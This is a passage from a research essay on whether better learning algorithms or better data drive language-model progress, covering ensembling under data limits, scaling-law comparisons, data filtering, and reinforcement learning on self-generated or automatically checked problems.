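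In June, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) reported 12.9 in *q0*. They collect many networks from a few long training runs instead of training each one from the beginning. The step size rises sharply every two epochs and then falls again. The large steps move the network away from its current solution, the small ones let it settle into another, and the group saves a copy at the end of each cycle. Each new copy also learns to match the previous copy's predicted probabilities, which is another form of distillation. The group then uses a small amount of held-out text to decide how much weight to give each copy in the ensemble.

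The next table applies the contest's reference curve to several of the group's reported losses. For an ensemble, the epoch count is the total across all its networks.

| Method | Epochs | Loss | Data efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training, one network | 1 | 3.802 | 2.3 |
| Ordinary training, one network | 4 | 3.365 | 4.0 |
| Eight separately trained networks | 256 | 3.048 | 10 |
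| Copies saved during two long runs | 256 | 3.003 | 12 |
| Copies saved during five long runs | 960 | 2.987 | 12.9 |

The reference curve is easy to beat at the low end. The nanochat models had a loss of 4.73 with 100 million tokens, so a single ordinary pass with the contest's own network counts as a 2.3-fold gain. Four passes raise the gain to fourfold, and reaching 12.9-fold took 240 times as many passes as that. Kim and colleagues used a stricter comparison, because their ordinary method could also repeat the text and use the best network size. Their 5.17-fold gain may therefore be as impressive as the contest's 12.9-fold gain.

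In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) trained on 100 million tokens and studied how to divide a limited amount of computation between larger networks, more epochs and more ensemble members. When they followed an earlier recipe that kept the weight decay fixed, the loss fell to 3.35 and then rose as they used more computation. They found that the best weight decay increases with both the number of epochs and the size of the network. With the right settings and ensembling, the loss was 3.27 with the same computation as that minimum, and below 3.20 with ten times as much. Since the text was the same, much of the apparent limit had come from the training recipe.

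### Learning from as many words as a child hears

The BabyLM challenge, now in its fourth year, also limits how much text a language model can learn from. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) limit the two standard tracks to 100 million and 10 million words, and add a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. The larger limit is about half of Patel's figure. The standard tracks allow ten passes through the text and any amount of computation, according to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026). The 2025 winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word track learned by filling in hidden words, and changed which words it hid as training went on.

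*Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) describes models that learn during training how to split words into tokens, whereas most models use a fixed method. The table compares one of them, trained on the 100-million-word set, with a model of the same architecture that used fixed tokens.

| Test | Guessing | Fixed tokens | Learned tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammar | 50.0% | 74.0% | 78.2% |
| Basic knowledge of the world | 50.0% | 52.4% | 55.4% |
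| Keeping track of objects in a text | 20.0% | 17.5% | 22.3% |
| Average of six tests | 42.9% | 49.4% | 53.7% |

With a second architecture, learned tokens raised the average by only 0.2 points. The better algorithm clearly helped with grammar, but even the better model did barely better than guessing at keeping track of objects. Children have seen and handled objects as well as heard about them, so the test isn't a fair comparison of learning algorithms. It does show how little these models learn from an amount of language that is enough for a child.

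### Would the gains last with more text?

Researchers developed all these methods on data sets that are tiny compared with a frontier model's, which supports Davidson's claim that they can find better learning algorithms without much data. But the improvements range from about 5 to 17 times, much less than he needs, since Patel puts the human advantage at thousands to millions. Even if the 17.5-fold gain in mathematics applied everywhere, a learner would need a further gain of nearly 60-fold to reach a thousandfold.

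Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens and expect the gain to persist beyond that. For each method, they fitted a formula for the lowest loss with D tokens, L = E + A/D^c. If two methods have the same E and c but different values of A, they reach the same loss when

A₁/D₁^c = A₂/D₂^c, so D₁/D₂ = (A₁/A₂)^(1/c).

The ratio doesn't depend on the amount of text, so a method that cuts the data needed by a factor of five on a small data set would do the same on a large one. The fitted exponents were indeed similar, between 0.23 and 0.24, and the values of E were between 1.89 and 1.96.

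That isn't precise enough to predict what happens at the frontier. At 20 trillion tokens, a hundred thousand times the original data set, the formula would put the best method only about 0.04 below ordinary training, but the estimates of E differ by 0.07. The saving at that scale could be larger than five, or there could be none.

The extra computation is easier to estimate. The 12.9-fold result in the Slowrun contest took 960 passes over 100 million tokens, or 96 billion tokens of training. A nanochat model reaches the same loss with about 1.3 billion tokens. The Slowrun entry therefore processed about 75 times as many tokens, and used larger networks.

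Baron and colleagues' rule of thumb is that ensembling becomes a better use of computation than training a single network when the budget exceeds about 14,000·U^1.9 arithmetic operations, where U is the number of unique tokens.

| Unique tokens | Computation at which ensembling starts to pay | Compared with training Chinchilla |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 million | 2 × 10^19 operations | 0.004% |
| 1 billion | 2 × 10^21 | 0.3% |
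| 1.4 trillion (Chinchilla's training set) | 2 × 10^27 | 2,800 times |

The last row is only a rough indication, because it extrapolates far beyond the experiments, which used at most 400 million tokens. Kim and colleagues estimate that computation for pre-training grows fourfold each year. At that rate, a developer with a fixed stock of text would need almost six years to go from Chinchilla's compute budget to the one in the table. For a specialised collection of a billion tokens, ensembling is already feasible.

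These methods will therefore probably help first in fields that have a small but useful collection of text, like the one used in the mathematics experiment. They may help less with the jobs that developers now pay experts to demonstrate, since none of these experiments used expert trajectories or reinforcement learning.

### An ideal algorithm

In a thought experiment, the AI researcher David Rein suggests that an ideal learning algorithm could train a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person, on data that people have already collected. Herbie Bradley replies that this assumes a miracle.

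Ray Solomonoff published a mathematical definition of an ideal learner in 1964. The learner averages the predictions of every computer program that could have produced the data. It gives a program that is K bits long a weight of about 2^(−K), so simpler explanations count for more. Mandal and colleagues cite Solomonoff's definition as an inspiration for combining many networks.

If a program of K bits describes the true source of the data, the learner gives that program a weight of about 2^(−K), so the probability it assigns to the whole text is at least 2^(−K) times what the true source would assign. Taking logarithms shows that the learner's total loss exceeds the true source's by at most about K bits, however long the text is. Nobody knows how long a program describing the source of all human writing would have to be, but if one gigabyte were enough, the extra loss over 40 trillion tokens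 would average no more than 0.0002 bits per token. Over 200 million tokens, the limit would be 40 bits per token, which is too loose to be useful.

Nothing in the mathematics requires a learner to use as much data as today's networks do, and to that extent it supports Rein. But no computer can run Solomonoff's learner, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, and there is no general way to tell which of them will ever produce an answer. By comparison, the largest ensemble in the Slowrun experiments used 480 saved copies of one kind of network. No one has shown how to close that gap, so Bradley's objection is strong against any forecast that depends on closing it.

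A better algorithm might find consequences of published experiments that everyone else had missed, but it couldn't fill gaps in what the data cover. If nobody had tested a new drug, several results might be consistent with all the existing data, and the algorithm could only estimate how likely each one was.

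## Did past progress come from better algorithms or from better data?

The experiments on scarce text kept the data fixed, so every gain had to come from the training method. Outside such experiments, a new model usually has a revised architecture and is trained on different text with more computation, so its scores don't show which change improved them. Davidson's argument assumes that researchers can keep finding much better learning algorithms. If past progress came mostly from better data, it is weaker evidence for that assumption.

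### How researchers measure software progress

Suppose one developer needed 10^24 operations to reach some test score in 2023, and another needed 10^23 in 2025. Compute efficiency improved tenfold, or by a factor of about 3.2 a year. Anything that cut the computation counts towards this gain, including a better optimiser, cleaner text, text written by a stronger model, or practice questions that resemble the test. Researchers define software progress as whatever remains after they account for computation, so it combines the effects of algorithms and data.

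In a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho reviewed estimates of how quickly AI models come to need less computation for the same capability. Some researchers pick a level of capability and track how much computation the models that reach it have needed over time. This can produce absurd results when there are few models to compare. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and did about as well with roughly a fifth of the computation. A fivefold gain every month would be a gain of 5^12, or 244 million times, a year. Other researchers fit a statistical model in which capability depends on computation and date. Ho used this method in 2024 and found a gain of 3 times a year, but he had assumed that all laboratories have equally good software at any given time, which he now calls clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower.

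The central estimates in Ho's list put the gain at 3-fold to 20-fold a year, with error ranges that together span about 1.1-fold to 300-fold. His own best guess, which includes the training that follows pre-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. He doubts that algorithms alone could explain such a rate. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold yearly gain implies about a millionfold gain between two models with fairly similar designs.

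The answer also depends on how researchers measure progress. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, points out that Ho's 2024 estimate used the loss on a fixed text, which better training data hardly improves. A model trained on textbooks and worked problems does better on exams, but not necessarily at predicting ordinary web pages. Estimates based on loss therefore leave out most of the progress from better data that exam-like benchmarks include.

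An exchange under Byrnes's essay shows how hard it is to tell from finished models whether progress came from better algorithms or better data. A commenter noted that Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, matched the score of two families of models from 2023 on a common-sense test while using about a tenth of the computation. The commenter took this as a sign of algorithmic progress that outsiders can't see. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training data had about 20 times as much text from books as theirs. Nobody has trained Gopher's network on the other models' text, so either explanation could be right.

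### Millidge's case for data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) argues that data should be counted as a separate source of AI progress, alongside computation and algorithms. His main example is a pair of open models, Qwen3 and the older Llama 2. They have nearly the same architecture and training setup, but Qwen3 does far better on benchmarks. Millidge attributes almost all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and contains a great deal of generated mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions aimed at the skills that benchmarks test. Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages. Millidge says it probably contains more information about things like obscure forum posts from 2008, which nobody measures.

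He compares this to the Flynn effect, the rise in human IQ scores over the twentieth century. A child drilled for an exam by their parents will outscore an equally gifted child who has never seen one. On this view, part of the measured progress comes from better preparation for the test.

Millidge writes from experience and admits his evidence is "theoretically just vibes". He makes exceptions, such as reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and thinks algorithms have recently begun to contribute more. Ho finds the case for data plausible but isn't sure the numbers support it, since some studies that tried to exclude models trained on other models' output still found very fast progress.

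Training on another model's output also makes it harder to tell where progress came from. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the computation. Researchers usually count only the student's training run, so part of the apparent gain comes from the computation already used to train the teacher.

### Did breakthroughs wait for data sets?

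An older version of the argument concerns breakthroughs rather than yearly rates. In *Datasets Over Algorithms* (2016), an essay for the website Edge, Alexander Wissner-Gross compared how old the main algorithm and the main data set were when each of six famous results was achieved.

| Breakthrough | Age of the algorithm | Age of the data set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recognising spontaneous speech, 1994 | 10 years | 3 years |
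| Deep Blue beats Kasparov at chess, 1997 | 14 | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet classifies photographs, 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's program plays Atari games, 2015 | 23 | 2 |
| Average | 18 | 2.7 |

Wissner-Gross suggests that the algorithms for many breakthroughs already exist in the literature and only need a good data set. In 2025, Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets* made a similar claim about language models, crediting each of four big breakthroughs to a new source of data.

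Wissner-Gross dates the algorithms and the data in his table differently. In most rows, he dates the algorithm to its earliest ancestor, although the winning system used a later variant. GoogLeNet was a new architecture in 2014, and its algorithm is 25 years old only if all convolutional networks count as the same algorithm. He uses more recent dates for the data. For example, he counts Watson's documents as one year old because someone had updated them the year before, though Wikipedia, one of the sources, was ten years old by then. If he dated algorithms by their latest update too, GoogLeNet's would be zero years old.

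The table omits computing power. Chips improved enormously during all of these delays, and Deep Blue relied on special hardware to search millions of positions a second. The Atari collection is a set of simulators in which a program produces its own experience, so it is closer to a test than to a stock of examples. We also can't tell from six successes how many good data sets led to nothing. The essay makes a reasonable case that a suitable data set is often the last thing needed, but that doesn't make the algorithm a minor factor.

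### Old recipes on new text

Millidge proposed testing this directly by training an old and a new recipe on old and new data, using the same amount of computation, to see where the gains come from. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran a larger version of this test. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe and one public collection of text. The earliest recipe was GPT-2's, and the latest was from OLMo-2, an open model. The earliest collection was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and the latest was UltraFineWeb, which is much larger and uses far more sophisticated filtering.

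1. They trained networks with computing budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 operations. At each budget they looked for the best split between network size and number of tokens.
2. They tested the networks on OLMES, a group of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice. They couldn't compare losses, because networks trained on different text are good at predicting different text.
3. For each newer recipe or collection, they found the smallest budget that matched the score of the older one. The ratio of the two budgets is the compute efficiency gain.

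At 10^19 operations, six years of better data gave a 12.0-fold gain, compared with 3.7-fold for six years of better recipes. Patel and Han also trained all 49 combinations of recipe and text at a smaller compute budget. A sum of two numbers, one for the recipe and one for the text, explained 88% of the variation in scores, so they describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent.

When Patel and Han measured both changes together, they found a gain of 1.57 times a year, which compounds to about 15 times over six years, with an error range of 11 to 20. If the gains from the two changes were independent in computation too, making both would give a gain of 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44 times.

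Because of the shortfall, the credit data should get depends on whether the text or the recipe changes first. If both separate figures start from the 2019 pair, switching to the new text first gives a 12-fold gain, and the new recipe then multiplies that by only 1.25. Switching recipes first gives a 3.7-fold gain, and the new text then multiplies that by 4. On a logarithmic scale, which turns multiplication into addition, data accounts for 92% of the total gain in the first order and 52% in the second, so it contributes more than the recipe in both, though barely in the second.

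Patel and Han say they measured the joint figure directly, but they don't explain the gap. One possible reason is that their test of independence adds benchmark points, while efficiency gains multiply computation. If scores rise quickly at small budgets and more slowly at large ones, a few extra points correspond to a lot of computation near 10^19 operations and much less at 7 × 10^17, where the new recipe and text together match the old score. The new recipe may also work better in larger runs. The 12% of variation that the simple sum leaves unexplained includes real interactions as well as noise, and Patel and Han trained each of the 49 combinations only once.

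### What the experiment leaves out

The experiment's largest budget, 10^19 operations, is about a ten-millionth of what a frontier model now uses. Patel and Han expect better filtering to matter less at frontier scale, because what a network stores matters less when it has capacity to spare. The experiment also can't measure how model research keeps training runs from becoming unstable or exhausting the chips' memory as networks and clusters grow, which has been the aim of much of the work on architectures. A change that makes a run of 10^26 operations possible may save no compute in a run of 10^19. Patel and Han therefore reject the conclusion that model research was unimportant.

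They also used the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and maximum text length in every run, so the results leave out improvements in either. They mainly tuned one training setting, the step size, although training settings affect the result a good deal. They expect the figure for recipes to be more uncertain than their error bars suggest.

The figure for data depends on the choice of benchmark. Models trained on the Pile, a 2020 collection that includes medical papers, patents, legal opinions and computer code, scored much worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han think this is because OLMES consists of general questions in English, and training on such documents helps little with those. The order might well be different on a test of programming or law. "Better data" here means better for these ten benchmarks, which is close to Millidge's point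 about exam preparation.

They also did not study data that experts or models produce for a purpose. Most of their datasets are subsets of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The 12-fold gain comes largely from choosing better pages from a finite stock, so such gains can't continue forever.

### Algorithms that gain from scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated which algorithms accounted for the 22,000-fold total gain that Ho estimated in 2024 for the period between 2012 and 2023. They trained every network on the same kind of text and measured only the loss, so better data could not contribute to the gains they found.

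The first experiments were ablations, which remove one improvement at a time and measure how much more computation the network then needs. In a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, changing where the network rescales its internal signals gave the largest gain, reducing the computation needed by a factor of 1.87. A better way of marking word order reduced it by a factor of 1.44, and newer training schedules by less than 1.05.

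The improvements helped less in combination than their separate gains implied, as in Patel and Han's experiment. Multiplying the separate gains from four changes made since 2017 predicts a 3.55-fold gain, but the four together gave 1.33-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, which would run worse than the original Model T because the parts no longer suit each other. Removing one modern part therefore exaggerates its value.

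Small improvements of this kind came nowhere near 22,000. The group then compared the Transformer with its predecessor, the LSTM, which processes text one token at a time. They trained both at a range of sizes and fitted the same formula to each:

L = 1.9 + A/C^g

C is the computation, and 1.9 is the estimated loss that no model can avoid. The exponent g was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer, so the Transformer's advantage grows with the size of the run. Setting the two losses equal shows that the LSTM needs computation proportional to C^(0.093/0.067) to match a Transformer trained with C. The ratio of the LSTM's computation to the Transformer's therefore grows as C^0.39, or by a factor of about 2.4 for every tenfold increase in C.

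Gundlach and colleagues extended these lines to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the typical budget for a notable model in 2023 according to the historical trend.

| Source of the gain | Estimated gain by 2023 |
| --- | --- |
| From the LSTM to an early Transformer | 352 times |
| Chinchilla's division of computation between network size and text | 3.7 times |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 times |
| Total | 3,360 times |

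The first two rows make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, and both grow with computation, so the yearly rate of progress depends on the baseline. If a company kept the same Transformer and only bought more chips, its algorithms would seem to improve by about 63% a year compared with the LSTM, but not at all compared with an ordinary Transformer. Measured software progress can therefore be fast even when there are few new discoveries.

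The weak point is the extrapolation. As Ho notes, the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations, so the estimate for 2023 extends the lines by about five orders of magnitude. The Transformer's advantage grows 2.4 times with each order of magnitude, so the extrapolation alone multiplies it by 80 or more. When the group changed the difference between the exponents by a quarter in either direction, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The paper's first version put the total at 6,930, about twice the current figure. LSTMs might also scale better with more tuning, which few people have attempted.

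Other algorithms may also depend on scale. The 2.6 in the table includes a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Tillman (2026), in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, cites two studies that found larger gains of 7 times at 10^22 operations and 20 times at 10^20. The studies disagree about the size of the effect, but both found that it grew with computation.

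### An algorithmic gain that consists of more text

The second row of the table is an odd kind of algorithm because it doesn't change the architecture or optimiser. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to spend most of any extra computation on a larger network. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected this with Chinchilla in 2022, showing that the amount of text should grow about as fast as the network, so the developer trains a smaller network on more text.

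The next table uses Gundlach and colleagues' formulas for the two rules. The last two rows go beyond the range they discuss in detail.

| Computation | Text under Kaplan's rule | Text under Chinchilla's rule | Compute efficiency gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3 × 10^22 operations | 43 billion tokens | 370 billion | 3.7 times |
| 10^24 | 140 billion | 4 trillion | 18 times |
| 10^26 | 480 billion | 50 trillion | 130 times |

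The gain and the extra text grow together. A developer who had only 43 billion tokens could still make the switch by repeating them for nearly nine epochs. By the formula that Muennighoff and colleagues fitted to repeated text, this would be as useful as about seven times that much new text, rather than nearly nine, and the gain would fall from 3.7 to about 3.0. So with a moderate shortage, this developer would lose only part of the benefit.

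In a severe data shortage, the gain can't keep growing as it does in the table. Chinchilla's rule requires more than 300 trillion tokens, the estimated stock of usable public text, once a training run exceeds roughly 3 × 10^27 operations. Beyond that, extra computation has to go into larger networks, much as under Kaplan's rule, or into more repetition. Data scarcity would then slow what researchers record as algorithmic progress, even though finding the rule took only a few hundred experiments on existing text.

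### Does the evidence favour data or algorithms?

Someone shared Millidge's essay on the forum LessWrong under the title *most algorithmic progress is data progress*, and at first cited a paper by Gundlach and colleagues as support. Commenters objected that the paper credits nearly all of the gain to architectures and the balance between model size and the amount of training text. The numbers in its first version left a factor of only about 3 for everything else, including data. One commenter added that data might still matter a great deal for benchmark scores, which the paper didn't measure. A co-author of the paper then wrote that the group didn't claim data filled the remaining gap, and that its measure couldn't capture many important improvements. The person who had shared the essay accepted the correction.

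The group designed the study without experiments on data sets, so the paper can't settle how much data contributed to what models can do. It does cite a comparison by other researchers in which most older web data sets were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency, though the makers of one newer data set claim a tenfold gain.

Patel and Han's result is easier to reconcile with the other group's than the headlines suggest. Their comparison starts in 2019, after the Transformer had replaced the LSTM, so it leaves out the largest algorithmic gain of the period. Both groups found modest improvements in ordinary training recipes since then. Byrnes, who has no experience training language models, reaches a similar conclusion from published work. He counts the Transformer, the Chinchilla correction, and perhaps another tenfold improvement since 2018.

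He also tried to explain how Karpathy's nanochat cut the cost of matching GPT-2 by a factor of about 600. He guesses that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, more efficient programming of the chips 2.5, and better data 8. He chose these factors to multiply to 600, so they show only that such a division is possible.

Records from the NanoGPT speedrun suggest that algorithms contributed more. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026) uses them to estimate progress by a factor of about 1.6 a year with data and network size held fixed, compared with Patel and Han's 1.24 for recipes. Over six years, these rates compound to factors of about 17 and 3.7. The speedrun estimate is probably inflated because contestants tune everything to one small network and one text. But the yearly recipes leave out some of the contest's better ideas, such as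 the Muon optimiser, so algorithms could probably have improved more than they did in published recipes.

### Is a better filter an algorithm?

These divisions of progress between algorithms and data all depend on what counts as data. Davidson's essay for Forethought treats filtering as an improvement in data quality. A commenter on Byrnes's essay argued that the filtering behind FineWeb-Edu, nanochat's training text, is an algorithmic improvement because a program does it. Another commenter made the same argument about synthetic data, which is produced by a model or program. AlphaGo Zero generated all its training games by playing itself, and few people would call its success an improvement in data.

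A data filter isn't part of a learning algorithm, defined as an architecture, loss function, optimiser and schedule. To judge the effects of scarcity, though, it is more useful to ask what each improvement needs from outside the laboratory.

| Improvement | Usual label | What it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A new optimiser | Algorithm | Some text to test it on |
| Chinchilla's rule | Algorithm | Much more text for each parameter |
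| A web filter | Data | A large stock of raw text |
| Self-play in a board game | Either | The exact rules |
| Distillation | Either | A better model or an ensemble |
| Expert demonstrations | Data | The experts' time |

Filtering requires a large supply of text because it discards so much. DCLM-Baseline, a well-known filtered collection, keeps about 3.8 trillion tokens of a 240-trillion-token archive. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested whether discarding so much text still helps when computation is plentiful. They took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, made five filtered versions that kept between 2% and 50% of it, and trained networks of several sizes on each version for many epochs.

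The smallest networks did better when trained on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered sample, however long they trained. But networks with 330 million parameters or more, given enough training, did best with the unfiltered sample. They could even learn from pages whose words the researchers had shuffled, because a shuffled page about France still shows that "Paris" and "France" occur together.

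Other work supports this. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) found that for models trained on captioned images, keeping only the top 10–20% of examples worked best in short training runs but lost its advantage as training repeated the same examples. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), keeping the top 3% of text worked best at small compute budgets, and the fitted formulas predict that at 10^23 operations the best share would be 10% for one dataset and 30% for another.

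The benefit of a strict filter therefore shrinks as computation increases, while the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows. Patel and Han's 12-fold gain from data probably overstates how much the same filters would help a frontier model, though they would still help. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on the whole 240-trillion-token archive without a filter might become the best choice at about 10^30 operations, roughly ten thousand times more than today's largest runs use. Until then, developers have more raw text than they have the computation to train on, so it helps to choose the right part of it.

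### Could automated researchers improve data too?

AI systems that do research might speed up progress in data as well as in algorithms, according to a comment by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that Patel and Han report. Many past improvements in pre-training data look like ones that automated researchers could test by training a network on each version of the data and comparing the results. If so, AI systems could greatly speed up progress even if most past progress came from better data.

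Greenblatt seems to be right about filters. Testing a filter takes the same steps as testing an optimiser, and thousands of candidate filters can draw on the same raw archive. But filters are hard to score well. An automated search that used OLMES to judge collections of text would have rejected the Pile, including the medical papers and legal opinions that a model might need for work in those fields. Greenblatt's point also applies only to data that someone already has. An experiment can't produce records of how accountants correct their mistakes, even if it shows that a model would benefit from them.

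## Can missing data for real jobs be generated or gathered quickly?

A company that lacks data for a job can have a model generate it, or it can record people doing the job. Models already generate much of their own training data in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers.

### Training on answers that a program can check

Patel describes this kind of reinforcement learning (RL) as data generation. The model attempts a problem many times, a program marks the attempts, and the model trains on the successful ones.

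A model that solves a problem in 5% of its attempts has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. The successful attempt is a worked solution that no expert had to write. The new information comes from the checker, which picks out the right attempt.

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) removed the need for people to supply problems by having one language model both invent programming problems and solve them. Each problem involves a short program, an input and the program's output. The model has to work out the output from the program and input, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several input-output examples.

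For the first two kinds of problem, training works like this:

1. The model writes a program and an input, after seeing some of its earlier problems and an instruction to make something different.
2. Python runs the program twice to find the output and confirm that it stays the same. The system discards programs that crash or use risky functions.
3. The model tries to solve the problem several times, and Python checks each answer.
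4. Each correct answer earns a reward of 1. The model also earns 1 − p for having invented the problem, where p is the share of attempts that succeeded. It earns nothing for the invention if p is 0 or 1, since such a problem teaches it nothing.

Zhao and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for programming. The model's average score rose from 56.6% to 61.6% on three programming tests and from 23.9% to 39.1% on six maths tests. Its overall average was higher than that of a similar model trained on 57,000 curated maths problems.

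The "zero" in the title refers only to this last stage of training, since the model had already learned from an enormous amount of human code. When the group started from Llama 3.1 8B, which was weaker at these tasks, the mathematics score rose only from 3.4% to 6.8%. The experiment with random rewards showed that Qwen models improve at mathematics rather easily, so some of the 15-point gain may have come from abilities the model already had.

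### Does the training help with other kinds of work?

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested the Absolute Zero models on a wider range of tasks, including law, finance and medicine. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same model before RL.

| Model size | Programming | Everything else |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 billion parameters | −6.3 | +2.6 |
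| 7 billion | +30.1 | −23.3 |
| 14 billion | +25.0 | +24.3 |

These results show no clear pattern, and the large gains may be partly an artefact. The odds ratio that Hu and colleagues report for the 7-billion-parameter model suggests that it solved only a few per cent of their programming problems before RL, but Zhao and colleagues had measured the same starting model at 80.5% on a standard programming test. The model may simply have failed to give its answers in the format that Hu and colleagues' tests required.

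Hu and colleagues found that 18 models trained with RL by various developers gained an average of 2.9 points on the kinds of task used in training and lost 3.2 points on others. Training on mathematics helped with programming, and vice versa. Models trained on mathematics, programming or both lost 0.3 points on tasks that depend on knowledge of a field, such as law or medicine.

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) helps explain when the benefits spread to other environments. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model in one simulated environment at a time and tested it in three others. In early experiments, scores in the unfamiliar environments fell as the score in the training environment rose. Realism mattered less than one might expect. Training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, led to better results in a simulated science laboratory than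 training on household chores, which look much more like laboratory work. The most useful environments required long plans and gave the model a lot of information to sort through. Adding irrelevant details to a training environment also improved the model's performance in other environments.

The most encouraging result comes from Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*. They trained a 122-billion-parameter model on 363 office tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars, files and web pages. None of the tasks involved software engineering, but the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software problems, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. The share of attempts in which it formally tested its own code rose from 37.5% to 73.3%. Checking one's work is useful in almost any job, so it makes sense that the habit would carry over.

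The experiment has several weaknesses. Mehta and colleagues work for Surge AI, which sells training data, and they trained the model only once. Before RL, they also fine-tuned it on 3,000 successful attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6, so some of the improvement may have come from imitating that model. An earlier Surge AI paper, *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (2026), used a simulated customer-support company and reported gains of 4.5 to 7.4 points on three outside tests.

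In these studies, RL seems to spread general ways of working further than knowledge of a particular field. Conversation is harder still to train for, because no program can check whether a reply is good. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts each. RL on checkable maths problems raised the model's score on a programming test from 58.5% to 82.9%, but its win rate on a test of open-ended conversation reached only 29.9%. Training on conversation prompts raised that rate to 61.2%, with replies scored by a reward model, a network trained on a large collection of human preferences. More checkable problems did not make up for the missing human judgements, as another developer's model trained with 46 times as many reached only 30.3%.

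### What happens without a reliable checker?

When there is no way to check answers, a model can attempt a problem many times and treat its most common answer as correct. Suppose it answers one problem correctly in 60% of its attempts. On another, it gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 50% of the time. Training on the most common answer pushes its accuracy towards 100% on the first problem and towards 0% on the second.

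This kind of training often helps early on, but *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) finds that it collapses if it continues for long. In that paper's simulations, models that were confident from the start never collapsed. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports the same early success and later collapse, but not with small training sets. The method therefore works best when the model can already answer most of the questions correctly, so it is of little use for an unfamiliar job.

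Training a model on problems it invents can also go wrong, even when a program checks the solutions. According to *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), Absolute Zero and similar systems often soon stop improving and sometimes get worse, partly because the model keeps reinforcing its own biases. The paper's remedy is to show the model up to five human examples when it writes a new problem. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) also recommends adding outside information. Both remedies require a small amount of human data.

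### Work that passes the tests but not the review

Programming has some of the best automatic checkers, but even these miss many faults. Reed's claim that software maintainers would reject almost half of the AI solutions that pass SWE-bench comes from a study by METR (2026). Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of these. After adjusting for that strictness, METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that pass the automatic tests. Some rejected changes only had poor style, but others broke other code or failed to fix the problem.

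METR's data don't support Reed's further suggestion that benchmark scores can rise without any rise in the share of work that maintainers would accept. That share also rose from older to newer models, though perhaps about ten points a year more slowly than the benchmark scores, a difference that is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. METR warns that the AI systems had one attempt and no feedback, unlike human programmers, and that better instructions might fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

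The main finding is a problem for generated training data, though, because if a developer used these tests as the only reward, RL would reinforce the changes that maintainers reject as strongly as the ones they accept. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that tests written for one particular fix can reject other valid solutions. A checker for legal advice or management would have to assess qualities that are even harder to test.

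### Can a model learn from generated text alone?

Models repeatedly trained on generated text tend to lose rare information. Suppose one in a million training documents describes an unusual procedure, and each document a model generates has the same one-in-a-million chance of describing it. If the model generates a million documents, there is a 37% chance that none of them will mention the procedure. In that case, a new model trained only on those documents could not learn it. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites several studies, including one by Shumailov and colleagues from 2024, showing that repeated training on a model's own output can make the range of that output collapse.

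Davidson acknowledges in his essay for Forethought that, with current methods, training on purely synthetic data often works less well than training on a mix that includes some human data. Kim and colleagues also kept real text in the mix when they trained student models on an ensemble's output. TabPFN learned from artificial tables alone, but its designers had modelled those tables on real ones.

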